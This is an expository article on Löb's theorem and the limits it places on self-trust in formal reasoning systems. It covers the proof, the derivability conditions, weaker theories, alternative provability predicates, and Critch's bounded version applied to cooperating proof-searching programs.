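# Löb's theorem and self-trust: which reasoning systems it limits

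## Löb's theorem: what it says, how it is proved and what it requires

Löb's theorem is a result in mathematical logic about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Martin Löb, a logician at the University of Leeds, published it in 1955. The theorem applies to any formal system strong enough for elementary arithmetic. For any statement in its language, such a system can prove "if this statement has a proof in this system, then it is true" only if it can prove the statement itself. Otherwise it cannot prove the conditional, even when the conditional is true.

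The result is surprising because someone who works from a set of axioms normally assumes that whatever follows from them is true, and it seems easy to state that assumption and derive it as another theorem. Researchers who study self-modifying agents, which are programs that rewrite themselves or build other programs to continue their work, have read the theorem as a limit on how far such an agent can trust its own reasoning or that of a successor like itself. Whether it limits a given agent depends on how the agent reasons. The theorem applies to formal systems with certain properties, and many reasoners, including humans, lack one or more of those properties or have them only loosely. The proof is short, and one can identify the line where it first uses each property.

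### Theories, proofs and numbers

A theory consists of starting sentences called axioms, rules of inference, and every sentence that can be derived from the axioms by those rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* also requires that a mechanical procedure be able to decide whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step obeys a rule. A computer can then check any purported proof line by line.

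Logicians write T ⊢ φ for "the theory T proves the sentence φ". A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory may prove falsehoods, as an example below shows.

The standard example of a theory is Peano Arithmetic (PA), which is about the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The number directly after a given number is called its successor. PA's axioms state that zero is not the successor of any number and that different numbers have different successors, and they define addition and multiplication step by step. PA also includes induction, with one axiom for each formula: if zero has the property the formula expresses, and the successor of every number with the property also has it, then every number has it.

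The sentences of PA are about numbers, so in 1931 Kurt Gödel coded formulas as numbers to let PA express statements about proofs. Suppose the symbol 0 gets the number 1 and the symbol = gets the number 2. The formula 0=0 then corresponds to the sequence 1, 2, 1, and one can turn this sequence into a single number by using its members as exponents of successive primes: 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Factorising 90 gives the formula back. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, so it can be coded as a single number in the same way. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, points out that other coding schemes would also work, provided that a computer can carry them out.

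Under such a scheme, "n codes a proof of the formula with code m" becomes a relation between two numbers. A computer can check whether it holds by decoding n, checking the lines and seeing whether the last one is the formula with code m. PA has a formula for this relation, Prf(n, m). For any particular n and m, PA proves Prf(n, m) if n codes a proof of the formula with code m, and proves ¬Prf(n, m) if it does not.

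Prf can be used to define the provability predicate. The sentence "there is a number n such that Prf(n, the code of φ)" is true exactly when φ has a proof in PA. Logicians abbreviate this sentence as □φ. It contains only the code number of φ, not φ itself, although the notation suggests otherwise. □φ is an ordinary sentence of arithmetic, like "there is a prime number between 90 and 100", but far longer.

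The expressions PA ⊢ φ and □φ are easy to confuse. The first is a statement about PA, made from outside it, that a proof of φ exists. The second is a formula in PA's own language, which PA may or may not prove. *Löb's Lemma*, an introduction to the theorem for newcomers, makes the same distinction between a symbol for what PA can prove and a shorthand for the way PA's own symbols express provability. When PA ⊢ □φ, PA has proved that a proof of φ exists, but it has not thereby proved φ.

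PA proves φ exactly when it proves □φ. If PA ⊢ φ, some number encodes the proof, and PA can verify this by calculation, so PA ⊢ □φ. The converse depends on the soundness of PA. Because PA proves only truths, PA ⊢ □φ implies that a proof of φ exists. An unsound theory may prove that φ is provable in it without proving φ.

### The theorem and the Riemann hypothesis

The theorem grew out of a puzzle about self-reference. Gödel had constructed a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to ¬□G, and had shown that PA, if consistent, does not prove G. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, whether PA proves a sentence H that it proves equivalent to □H. The answer isn't obvious, because H is true if it has a proof and false if it has none, and neither case leads to an obvious contradiction.

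Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that PA proves H. His first version of the argument dealt with Henkin's sentence alone, and the journal's referee suggested the general formulation that now bears his name:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

T is PA or any other theory that meets the conditions below, □ stands for provability in T, and φ is any sentence in T's language. Henkin's sentence H is a special case, because the equivalence of H and □H includes the conditional □H → H.

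The converse of Löb's theorem is trivial, because a theory that proves φ also proves "if X, then φ" for any X, including □φ. Together, the theorem and its converse imply that T proves □φ → φ exactly when T proves φ. The self-trust schema asserts □φ → φ for every sentence φ. Logicians call it the soundness schema or the local reflection schema. *Löb's theorem*, in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes PA's failure to prove this schema as "a problem of self-trust".

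Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrates the theorem with the Riemann hypothesis, an open conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of the primes. The hypothesis has equivalents that concern only whole numbers, so PA can express it. A careful person who has no idea whether the hypothesis is true might still claim that if PA proves it, then it is true. This sounds like a claim about PA's reliability and seems to commit the speaker to nothing about the zeros.

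If PA could prove that conditional, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove the Riemann hypothesis. A statement about reliability would have settled a major problem in mathematics without any work on the problem itself. If the hypothesis were false, PA would have proved a falsehood, which is why Critch calls the outcome very bad news for the soundness of the proof system. PA can therefore prove the conditional only if it can also prove the Riemann hypothesis, and anyone who had a proof of the hypothesis would have little use for a proof of the conditional.

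### The three derivability conditions

Löb's argument does not depend on the details of PA or of the coding. It uses three properties of □, the derivability conditions, which have to hold for all sentences φ and ψ:

- D1. If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
- D2. T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3. T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had stated a more complicated set of conditions in a 1939 textbook. Löb's paper lists five conditions, four from that textbook and one that he added and proved himself. His proof of the theorem uses only three of the five, and those three are the ones in use today.

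Under D1, if T proves a sentence, T also proves that the sentence is provable in T. PA satisfies D1 because it proves Prf(n, m) whenever Prf(n, m) holds. Under D2, provability respects modus ponens, the rule for inferring ψ from "if φ then ψ" and φ. Writing a proof of φ → ψ followed by a proof of φ, then adding ψ as the last line, gives a proof of ψ. PA can describe this operation on code numbers and prove that it always works.

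D3, the counterpart of D1 inside the theory, is harder to establish. It requires T to prove that if φ is provable, then it is provable that φ is provable. Löb's derivation rests on the form of the sentence □φ, which states that some number x passes a computable test, f(x) = 0. If a number passes the test, a calculation shows this, and one can convert the calculation into a formal proof. D3 requires PA to prove this general fact, whereas D1 requires only that it be true. *The Unprovability of Consistency* says that writing out the proof takes about a dozen tedious pages and refers readers elsewhere for them.

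D1 requires a proof of φ in PA, and D3 assumes that one exists, so neither applies to φ merely because φ is true. D1 is often misread as the formula φ → □φ, "if φ is true, then it is provable". PA does not prove this formula in general. If it did, it would prove something false, since Gödel's sentence G is true but has no proof in PA.

The three conditions do not require □ to be about proofs, as an exercise in the same chapter shows. If □φ means "the code of φ is the code of a sentence", PA proves □φ for every sentence φ, so D1, D2 and D3 hold trivially. Löb's theorem then applies but is harmless, since PA proves "if φ is a sentence, then φ" exactly when it proves φ. This toy example shows that whether the theorem applies to a predicate depends on the predicate's logical behaviour, not its meaning. A predicate for an agent's beliefs therefore falls under the theorem if it satisfies the conditions,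 however the agent arrives at those beliefs.

If T had a truth predicate for its own language, it would prove "φ is true if and only if φ" for every sentence φ. The predicate would meet all three conditions, and T would prove every instance of the self-trust schema, "if φ is true, then φ". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove every sentence and so be inconsistent. Therefore no consistent theory of this kind has its own truth predicate, a result associated with Alfred Tarski.

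### The diagonal sentence

The remaining ingredient is a sentence L such that

T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ).

L is a diagonal sentence, meaning that T proves L equivalent to a claim about L's own provability. Here the claim is that if L is provable, then φ. Finding such a sentence takes some ingenuity because a sentence cannot contain itself, and Löb gives the construction explicitly.

Let sub(k, l) be the code of the expression that results when one takes the expression with code k and writes the numeral for l in place of its variable a. A computer can calculate this function, so T can express it. Now write down the following formula, which contains the variable a:

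"the formula with code sub(a, a) is provable" → φ.

Like every formula it has a code number. Call this number f, and write f in place of a:

"the formula with code sub(f, f) is provable" → φ.

L mentions the provability of the formula with code sub(f, f), and that formula is L itself. This is because L was formed by taking the expression with code f and writing f in place of its variable, and sub(f, f) is defined as the code of the result. L contains a description of a calculation whose output is L's own code, so it can refer to itself without containing itself.

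The same method works for any property that T can express in place of "if provable, then φ". This is the diagonal lemma. Critch credits it to Rudolf Carnap in 1934 and proves an extended form for every first-order theory that can represent all computable functions. In a first-order theory, the quantifiers "for all" and "there is" range over individual objects such as numbers. The lemma also yields Gödel's G and Henkin's H.

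### The proof, line by line

Löb's paper ends with an informal argument similar to the proof, now known as Curry's paradox. Let A be any sentence, and let B be the sentence "If B is true, then A is true." Suppose B is true. Then what B states holds, so if B is true, A is true. Since we supposed that B is true, A is true. We have therefore shown that if B is true, then A is true. This is exactly what B states, so B is true without the supposition, and hence A is true. The same argument would prove any sentence, and *The Unprovability of Consistency* uses it to prove that Santa Claus exists.

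The proof of Löb's theorem follows the same steps, with "provable" in place of "true". The step from "A is true" to A is always allowed, which lets the argument about truth prove any sentence at all. A system cannot in general prove that □φ implies φ, so the theorem assumes that it can for a single sentence φ and concludes only that the system proves φ.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
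| 1 | L ↔ (□L → φ) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | L → (□L → φ) | one half of line 1 |
| 3 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | line 2 and D1 |
| 4 | □L → □(□L → φ) | line 3 and D2 |
| 5 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | line 4 and D2 |
| 6 | □L → □□L | D3 |
| 7 | □L → □φ | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □φ → φ | assumption of the theorem |
| 9 | □L → φ | lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | L | line 9 and the other half of line 1 |
| 11 | □L | line 10 and D1 |
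| 12 | φ | lines 9 and 11 |

Lines 1 to 7 do not use the assumption. Line 2 is a theorem of T, so D1 lets us put a box in front of it. Applying D2 twice distributes the box over the outer arrow and then the inner one. This gives line 5, which says that if L is provable, and it is also provable that L is provable, then φ is provable. D3 removes the second condition, because the provability of L implies the provability of □L. The result is line 7, "if L is provable, so is φ", which holds for any φ. *Löb's Lemma* recommends stating this part of the proof as a separate result, because the theorem becomes much easier to understand once one sees how little of the proof uses the assumption.

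Line 8 introduces the assumption, which lets us replace "φ is provable" at the end of line 7 with φ. The result, line 9, is the claim to which L is equivalent, so T proves L at line 10. Until then, the provability of L was only supposed, in the antecedents of conditionals. Now D1 gives a proof of □L, and φ follows from □L and line 9.

The proof uses the diagonal lemma once, D1 twice, D2 twice and D3 once. Its other steps use only the elementary logic of "if … then". Löb observed that the informal paradox does not use the word "not". The formal proof does not use negation either, so a reasoner does not escape the theorem merely by treating negation unusually.

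Computer-checked versions are good evidence that this list of requirements is complete. The Archive of Formal Proofs is a library of proofs written for Isabelle, a program that checks every inference and allows no unstated premises. Its entry *Löb's Theorem* proves the theorem abstractly, assuming the three conditions and a sentence with the property of L in addition to the ordinary apparatus of formulas and deduction. Bailitis (2024), in *Löb's Theorem*, verified the result for one concrete theory, the set theory HF, building on Lawrence Paulson's earlier verification of Gödel's theorems.

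T can also carry out Löb's argument about itself. Its own version of the theorem is the formula

T ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

In words, T proves that if self-trust for φ is provable, then φ is provable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, this principle and D2, with the usual rules, form a complete logic of provability. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that this logic yields every general principle about provability in PA that PA can prove and that is expressible with □ and propositional connectives. PA therefore has no further principle of that form from which it could derive a more permissive kind of self-trust.

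### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

When φ is a contradiction such as 0=1, written ⊥, the instance of the self-trust schema is □⊥ → ⊥, "if a contradiction is provable, then it is true". Since ⊥ is false, this is equivalent to ¬□⊥, "no contradiction is provable", meaning that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this statement, T also proves ⊥. A consistent theory that meets the theorem's conditions therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. PA, for example, cannot prove even this instance of the schema, whose truth seems least open to doubt.

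Conversely, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies Löb's theorem. Suppose that T ⊢ □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to T as a new axiom. The enlarged theory proves ¬□φ, which says that T does not prove φ. But T fails to prove φ exactly when T + ¬φ is consistent, so the enlarged theory has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves φ. This explains why the self-trust schema is so much stronger than it looks. A proof of □φ → φ must still hold when ¬φ is assumed, and under that assumption it becomes a proof of consistency.

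*The Unprovability of Consistency* notes that a theory's proof of its own consistency is no evidence that the theory is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that states its consistency. According to the chapter, a theory's inability to prove its own consistency matters because of what it implies for pairs of theories. If the set theory in which mathematicians formalise most of their subject cannot prove its own consistency, then no weaker theory can prove it either. Hilbert had hoped for a consistency proof by elementary means.

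Gödel's theorem also gives the promised example of a theory that is consistent but unsound. The theory is PA with the added axiom □⊥, "PA proves a contradiction". It is consistent if PA is, because it could yield a contradiction only if PA refuted the added axiom, and PA would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. But the axiom is false. The new theory proves that a contradiction can be derived from PA's axioms, and hence from its own, when no such derivation exists. A consistent reasoner can therefore be wrong about what it can prove. The new theory also proves that 0 is not 1, so it refutes an instance of its own self-trust schema.

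### What the theorem leaves open

Löb's theorem concerns which sentences of the form □φ → φ can be derived from PA's axioms, where □ stands for provability in PA. It does not cast doubt on any theory. If PA is sound, as almost all mathematicians believe, every such sentence is true, whether or not PA can prove it.

A stronger theory may well supply the derivation. Standard set theory can define truth for sentences about the natural numbers, and it proves that every theorem of PA is true. One can also extend a theory T by adding as axioms all the sentences □φ → φ, where □ means provability in T. If T is sound, so is the extended theory. But the extended theory has its own provability predicate, and Löb's theorem applies to that predicate too. Repeating the step gives an ever longer sequence of theories, each of which proves all these sentences for its predecessors' provability predicates but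 not all of them for its own.

A proof that needs further and stronger assumptions will hardly reassure someone who doubts the theory, but it is enough for someone who already accepts the theory and only wants that acceptance written down as a theorem somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reading too much into Gödel's second theorem, which is about derivability in one particular system. For many theories, a conclusive argument for consistency is possible outside the system.

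Third, Löb's theorem does not prevent T from proving, for any particular number n and sentence φ, the claim "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ". If n does code a proof of φ, then T proves φ and therefore the conditional. If it does not, T verifies this by calculation, and the conditional holds because its first part is false. T can therefore prove the claim for each number separately. But unless T proves φ, it cannot prove the single sentence "if some number codes a proof of φ, then φ", which covers all numbers at once.

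The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of this gap. For each number x, PA proves that x does not code a proof of a contradiction, but it does not prove the general statement that no number does. Similarly, T allows reasoning with proofs at hand, but not a blanket endorsement of proofs that nobody has exhibited yet. The theorem therefore matters to an agent that must decide now whether to rely on a successor's future proofs.

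### A checklist for reasoners

The theorem can apply to a reasoner that is not a theory of arithmetic, but only if the reasoner has a counterpart for each of the four things the proof uses.

1. **The reasoner can express claims about its own conclusions.** For each sentence φ in its language there must be another sentence, □φ, to the effect that the reasoner concludes φ. PA acquires such sentences through coding. A system whose language describes only the positions of chess pieces, with no means of coding anything else, has none, and the question of self-trust cannot even arise in it.

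2. **The reasoner can form diagonal sentences.** It needs a sentence L that it can prove equivalent to □L → φ. This is a separate demand, as one can see from S4, a system of modal logic (the logic of operators such as "necessarily" and "knows that") in which □ obeys D1, D2 and D3 and the self-trust schema holds for every sentence. S4 is consistent: delete every box from its axioms and they turn into plain truths of logic. Löb's argument cannot start there, because S4 does not provide the sentence L. Logics of knowledge commonly take □φ → φ as an axiom, on the ground that nobody can know what is false, and they too stay consistent so long as nothing in them plays the part of the diagonal lemma.

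3. **The reasoner's conclusions meet the three derivability conditions.** It must recognise its own conclusions as conclusions (D1), know that they are closed under modus ponens (D2), and know that it recognises them (D3). It must also in fact draw the elementary consequences of what it has concluded, since lines 7, 9, 10 and 12 of the proof depend on that. These are demanding ideals. A person who forgets half of what she once worked out, or never puts two of her beliefs together, does not satisfy them.

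4. **"Trust" means asserting □φ → φ inside the system.** The theorem limits what a reasoner can derive about the link between its conclusions and the truth. An engineer who relies on the output of a theorem prover shows trust in another sense, and so does a program that carries out whatever instruction it has proved correct. In neither case does □φ → φ have to appear among the conclusions of the system itself.

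If a reasoner fails to meet even one of these requirements, Löb's proof does not apply to it. Other results may still limit how far it can trust itself, as they do for agents that assign probabilities to their beliefs.

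## Theorem provers with weaker axioms, altered proof predicates or limited proof length

Logicians have built formal systems that lack something Löb's proof uses, by weakening the axioms of arithmetic or replacing the formula that expresses provability. Some of these systems prove their own consistency, but none proves the whole self-trust schema for its own conclusions. Real theorem provers also differ from PA because they only search for proofs up to a certain length. A version of Löb's theorem holds for bounded proofs too, so this limit matters less than one might expect.

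### Willard's self-verifying theories

The most direct way to get a theory that proves its own consistency is to add that claim as an axiom. The axiom has to cover itself, since otherwise the new theory would prove the consistency of only the old one. The axiom is therefore the sentence "there is no proof of 0=1 from the other axioms together with this sentence." Stephen Kleene described how to write such a sentence, but he and later logicians noted that adding it may make a theory inconsistent. Adding it to PA does, because the enlarged theory still meets the conditions of Gödel's second theorem, under which any theory that proves its own consistency also proves 0=1.

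Dan Willard, a researcher at the State University of New York at Albany, looked for theories weak enough to remain consistent when given an axiom asserting their own consistency. In *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011), he calls a theory self-justifying relative to a method of deduction if it is consistent and proves that the method derives no contradiction from its axioms. The definition requires consistency separately because inconsistent theories can also prove this.

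Willard's theories prove less about addition and multiplication than PA does. In PA these are operations, so any two numbers have a sum and a product. Willard treats them as relations between three numbers. His theories can express that x times y equals z, but they do not prove that multiplication is total, meaning that every x and y have such a z.

Multiplication matters because it produces large numbers quickly. Starting from 2, ten doublings give 2,048, while ten squarings give a number with 309 digits. Proofs about proofs need this growth because, under an economical coding, the code of two strings written one after the other is roughly the product of their codes. The usual argument for D2 joins a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ, so a theory that cannot prove that products exist cannot prove in general that the joined proof exists.

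How much arithmetic a theory must give up depends on what counts as a proof. An ordinary Hilbert-style proof derives new lines from axioms and earlier lines by modus ponens. A semantic tableau proof of φ assumes ¬φ and splits it into simpler parts, branch by branch, until every branch contains a contradiction. The two methods yield the same theorems, but a tableau cannot use an earlier theorem as a lemma, so it may be enormously longer. A weak theory cannot prove that the methods agree, so it may prove that no tableau proof of 0=1 exists without proving the same for ordinary proofs. The results below are due to Willard, Pavel Pudlák, Robert Solovay and others.

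| Operations the axioms declare total | Own consistency, tableau proofs | Own consistency, ordinary proofs |
|---|---|---|
| none | some theories prove it | some theories prove it |
| successor | some theories prove it | no natural theory proves it |
| successor and addition | some theories prove it | no natural theory proves it |
| successor, addition and multiplication | no natural theory proves it | no natural theory proves it |

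A theory in the top row leaves open whether there is a largest number, but many of these theories still prove every theorem of PA that says "all numbers pass this computable test", once it is rewritten in terms of relations. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement of this form, so if PA proves the hypothesis, they do too. They are much weaker on claims that something always exists. An agent that reasoned in such a theory could not prove that a program for multiplying two numbers always produces an output, although a system meant to verify software should be able to prove something this basic.

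The gain in self-trust is also small. A self-justifying theory has the instance of the schema for 0=1, but Willard, in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, says his theories are too weak for their canonical reflection principle, which would let them infer that a statement is true from the fact that it is provable. The consistency statement is an axiom, which Willard compares to an instinctive faith and concedes is less than a full proof. Evidence that this faith is justified comes from mathematicians who study the theory from outside, using stronger assumptions.

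### Rosser's and Feferman's predicates

One can also keep every axiom of PA and replace □ by another formula that is true of the same sentences. *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (Kurahashi 2019) describes several such formulas, of which Andrzej Mostowski's is the simplest. Let Mφ be the formula "some number codes a proof of φ and does not code a proof of 0=1". PA proves ¬M(0=1) because M(0=1) contradicts itself.

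Mostowski's predicate satisfies D1 and D3, so D2 has to fail, and one can see where. If D2 held, PA would prove

M(0=0 → 0=1) → (M(0=0) → M(0=1)).

PA proves M(0=0) and ¬M(0=1), so it would also prove ¬M(0=0 → 0=1). But 0=0 → 0=1 is provable exactly when 0=1 is. So PA would prove its own consistency in the ordinary sense, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

Barkley Rosser's predicate, which he introduced to strengthen Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, applies the same condition to every sentence. Let Rφ be the sentence "some number codes a proof of φ, and no number up to and including it codes a proof of ¬φ". A proof counts only if no refutation comes before it. PA proves ¬R(0=1) by the following argument. Let n be the code of some proof that 0≠1. If R(0=1) held, the proof of 0=1 would need a code smaller than n, since otherwise the refutation would come first. PA can check the finitely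 many numbers below n and show that none codes a proof of 0=1. The same argument shows that PA proves ¬Rφ for every sentence φ that it refutes.

If PA is consistent, no theorem has a refutation, so R is true of exactly the sentences that have proofs. But PA cannot prove that R and □ agree. It proves ¬R(0=1), so if it also proved □(0=1) → R(0=1), it would prove ¬□(0=1), its ordinary consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. PA's proof that it is consistent in Rosser's sense therefore does not yield a proof that it is consistent in the usual sense.

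Every Rosser predicate satisfies D1, and by Löb's argument none satisfies both D2 and D3. Whether D2, D3 or both fail depends on the order in which the coding lists the proofs, and Kurahashi reports constructions for all three cases. D2 can fail because the proofs of φ → ψ and φ may come before any refutations of them, while a refutation of ψ comes before its proof. This could happen only if PA were inconsistent, but PA cannot prove that it doesn't happen.

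With altered predicates, it also matters which sentence expresses consistency. *Modal logical aspects of provability predicates and consistency statements* (2025) notes that "no sentence is provable together with its negation" is a reasonable alternative to "0=1 is not provable". For the ordinary predicate, PA proves that the two are equivalent. For Mostowski's predicate, PA proves only that 0=1 is not provable, since M would accept both 0=0 and 0≠0 if PA were inconsistent. Kurahashi constructs a Rosser predicate that satisfies D2 and for which PA proves the stronger statement, that no sentence is provable together with its negation, as well. He also constructs Rosser predicates that meet the older conditions of Hilbert and Bernays, so those conditions, unlike Löb's, do not guarantee that the theory cannot prove "0=1 is not provable".

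Solomon Feferman defined a proof predicate that takes the axioms of PA in the order of their codes and admits each one only if it and all the axioms before it are consistent together. Fφ means that φ follows from the admitted axioms. PA proves ¬F(0=1) as follows. If every initial segment of the list is consistent, all the axioms are admitted, and any contradiction would use only finitely many of them, which lie in one of the consistent segments. If some initial segment is inconsistent, the admitted axioms are those before the last axiom of the shortest such segment, and they are consistent. In both cases, 0=1 does not follow from the admitted axioms.

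Feferman's predicate satisfies D1, because PA can prove the consistency of any particular finite set of its own axioms. It also satisfies D2, but not D3. The proof of D3 for the ordinary predicate relies on the fact that a calculation can confirm that a number codes a proof. With Feferman's predicate, no calculation can confirm that an axiom is admitted, since this requires that none of infinitely many possible proofs ends in a contradiction. *A smart child of Peano's* (1995) studies a close relative, "some consistent fragment of PA proves φ", where the fragments restrict induction to formulas of limited complexity.

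*Peano's Smart Children* (Visser, 1989) treats these predicates as descriptions of systems that prove the same theorems as PA but also have a procedure for correcting themselves. For Rosser's predicate, the procedure is easy to program. Before it outputs φ, the program checks every number up to the code of the proof it has found, and it withholds φ if one of them codes a refutation of φ. The sentence ¬R(0=1) then states that the program never outputs 0=1, and PA proves it. A program for Feferman's predicate would have to accept axioms provisionally and, if a contradiction turned up, withdraw them and everything that depended on them.

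These systems achieve consistency by filtering proofs. When two proofs contradict each other, Rosser's filter keeps the conclusion whose proof has the smaller code, regardless of which conclusion is true. Relying on the system's conclusions requires the rest of the self-trust schema, which changing the predicate does not provide.

### Montague's theorem

In 1963, the philosopher and logician Richard Montague published a proof that using a single predicate of sentences to represent necessity or idealised knowledge leads to inconsistency, as *A theorem concerning syntactical treatments of nonidealized belief* (2001) recounts. Let Aφ be any formula meaning "I accept φ", and suppose that T proves Aφ → φ for every φ and satisfies D1 for A. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence N that amounts to "I do not accept this sentence".

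| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N ↔ ¬AN | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | AN → N | self-trust schema |
| 3 | AN → ¬AN | lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | ¬AN | line 3 |
| 5 | N | lines 1 and 4 |
| 6 | AN | line 5 and D1 |

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other. The argument does not use D2 or D3, so it still applies to predicates that violate them. Rosser's and Feferman's predicates both satisfy D1, so for each there is a sentence N for which PA does not prove the corresponding instance of self-trust.

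The restriction is still milder than Löb's. With the ordinary provability predicate, PA proves □φ → φ only for sentences φ that it proves. With Rosser's predicate, PA also proves it for every sentence it refutes, including 0=1, and Montague's argument shows only that some instances are missing. A theory can therefore prove its own consistency, stated with Rosser's predicate, without proving the full schema, which is much stronger.

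To keep the schema, a system has to give up D1 or the diagonal sentence N. Without D1, it could derive N but never derive that N is provable. Without N, it resembles the modal logic S4. It could also assert self-trust only for a class of sentences that excludes N. *Montague's Theorem and Modal Logic* defends the use of predicates for notions such as necessity, arguing that the theorem counts against them only under a further assumption that is far from trivial.

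### A bounded version of Löb's theorem

Every theorem prover that runs on a computer has limited time and memory. The formula □ₖφ means "φ has a proof of at most k characters". For each fixed φ and k, PA proves □ₖφ → φ, because only finitely many strings have at most k characters and PA can check them one by one. The number of strings grows exponentially with k, so this argument is far longer than the proofs it covers. A single argument for all k would be preferable.

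Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for this situation. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a computable function that sets the length limit for each k. Suppose that

T ⊢ for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

and that f grows fast enough:

f(k) ≻ E(O(lg k)).

Then there is a threshold K such that

T ⊢ for all k > K, p(k).

The growth condition compares f with the number of characters T needs to prove that a proof exists. The function E bounds this number: if φ has a proof of n characters, T can prove that fact in at most E(n) characters. The binary logarithm lg k is roughly the number of binary digits of k, and O(lg k) allows any constant multiple of it. The sign ≻ means that f(k) eventually exceeds every constant multiple of the right-hand side. If E(n) is proportional to n, f only has to grow faster than lg k, which is about 332 for k = 10¹⁰⁰.

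Critch's proof follows Löb's line by line while tracking proof lengths. He chooses a smaller limit g(k), between lg k and f(k), and a diagonal formula ψ(k) that T proves equivalent to □_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k). Löb's argument then gives a proof, of some fixed length, that ψ(k) holds for all sufficiently large k. A few more lines containing the digits of k turn this into a proof of ψ(k) for a particular k, adding roughly lg k characters. For large k, this proof fits within g(k) characters, so p(k) follows. The growth condition lets T verify such a proof without exceeding f(k).

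When p(k) is the same sentence φ for every k, the premise amounts to ordinary self-trust for φ, because every proof has some finite length. The conclusion is then φ itself, as in Löb's original theorem.

### Two programs that cooperate on a proof

Critch applied the theorem to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In his version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the opponent does. Critch's players are programs that can read each other's source code. Moshe Tennenholtz had studied a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two copies cooperate, but adding a comment to the code of one makes them defect.

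Critch's FairBotₖ instead searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. If its opponent is a program that always cooperates, FairBotₖ finds the short proof and cooperates for large enough k.

Two FairBots seem bound to defect. Each waits for a proof that the other will cooperate, the other's cooperation depends on a proof about the first, and neither has any instruction to take the first step. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked got the answer wrong at first. Let p(k) be the statement "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBotₖ finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true. This follows from the code of the program, and T can prove it for all k:

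T ⊢ for all k, □ₖ p(k) → p(k).

Here f(k) = k, which outgrows E(O(lg k)) if checking proofs takes reasonably little computation. By the bounded theorem, T then proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. This general proof has a fixed length, so once k is large enough, a proof of p(k) fits within the limit, and both programs find it and cooperate.

Löb's theorem is a tool here. The premise has the form of self-trust, but T can prove it without trusting its own reasoning, because the program makes p(k) true whenever it finds a proof. If T is sound, FairBot also cannot be exploited, because T cannot prove that a defecting opponent will cooperate. Critch extended the result to any two programs that cooperate if they find a proof that the other will cooperate, provided their search limits grow sufficiently with the length of the opponent's code.

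The same mechanism can produce defection. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) examines a program that searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" and defects if it finds one. A proof that the program defects would also prove this conditional, because the first part would be false, so the program would defect. Its defection is self-fulfilling in the same way as FairBot's cooperation. With a large enough limit on its proof search, it defects against every opponent, including one that always cooperates, although Critch and two co-authors had stated the opposite in 2022.

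Critch's application depended on an estimate of E. He thought it reasonable to expect that checking a proof inside the system takes a number of characters proportional to the proof's length, but he did not prove this for a particular system. Duclaux and colleagues chose a specific system, PA with two extra constants for the actions, and proved a weaker bound, in which the number of characters is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the length of the proof. This bound is enough because the argument only requires checking proofs whose length is a power of lg k, and any power of lg k is eventually smaller than k. They verified the bounded theorem and the cooperation of two FairBots, which they call DupocBots, in the proof assistant Lean. Proving the bound on checking took 96,000 of the roughly 159,000 lines of code. Language models wrote most of the code, but Lean checks every step.

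The result shows that a threshold exists, but it may be too high to reach in practice. If we ignore constants and take the degree-16 bound at face value, (lg k)¹⁶ stays below k only once k exceeds about 10³². Checking may take far less computation than this bound suggests. But Duclaux and colleagues call even the finite proof searches computationally impractical, and they proved theorems about what the programs do instead of running them.

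### What a length limit changes

Limiting proof length creates a separate difficulty, because proving that a search has failed can take a longer proof than the search allowed. For example, suppose a program searches for a proof, of at most k characters, that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the proof system is sound, the search fails and the program defects, since finding the proof would make the program cooperate and the proven statement false. If the system could always prove that a search had failed within that search's own limit, it would have a proof of at most k characters that the program defects. The search would then have found that proof, which contradicts its failure.

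Duclaux and colleagues give an example in which this affects cooperation. One program defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent's code is identical to that of a particular third program. Against FairBot its search fails, so it cooperates. But FairBot needs a proof, within k characters, that the program cooperates. Such a proof has to establish that a search with the same limit fails, and nobody knows whether it fits within k characters. Duclaux and colleagues formalised 78 pairings of twelve programs, and 9 remained open for similar reasons.

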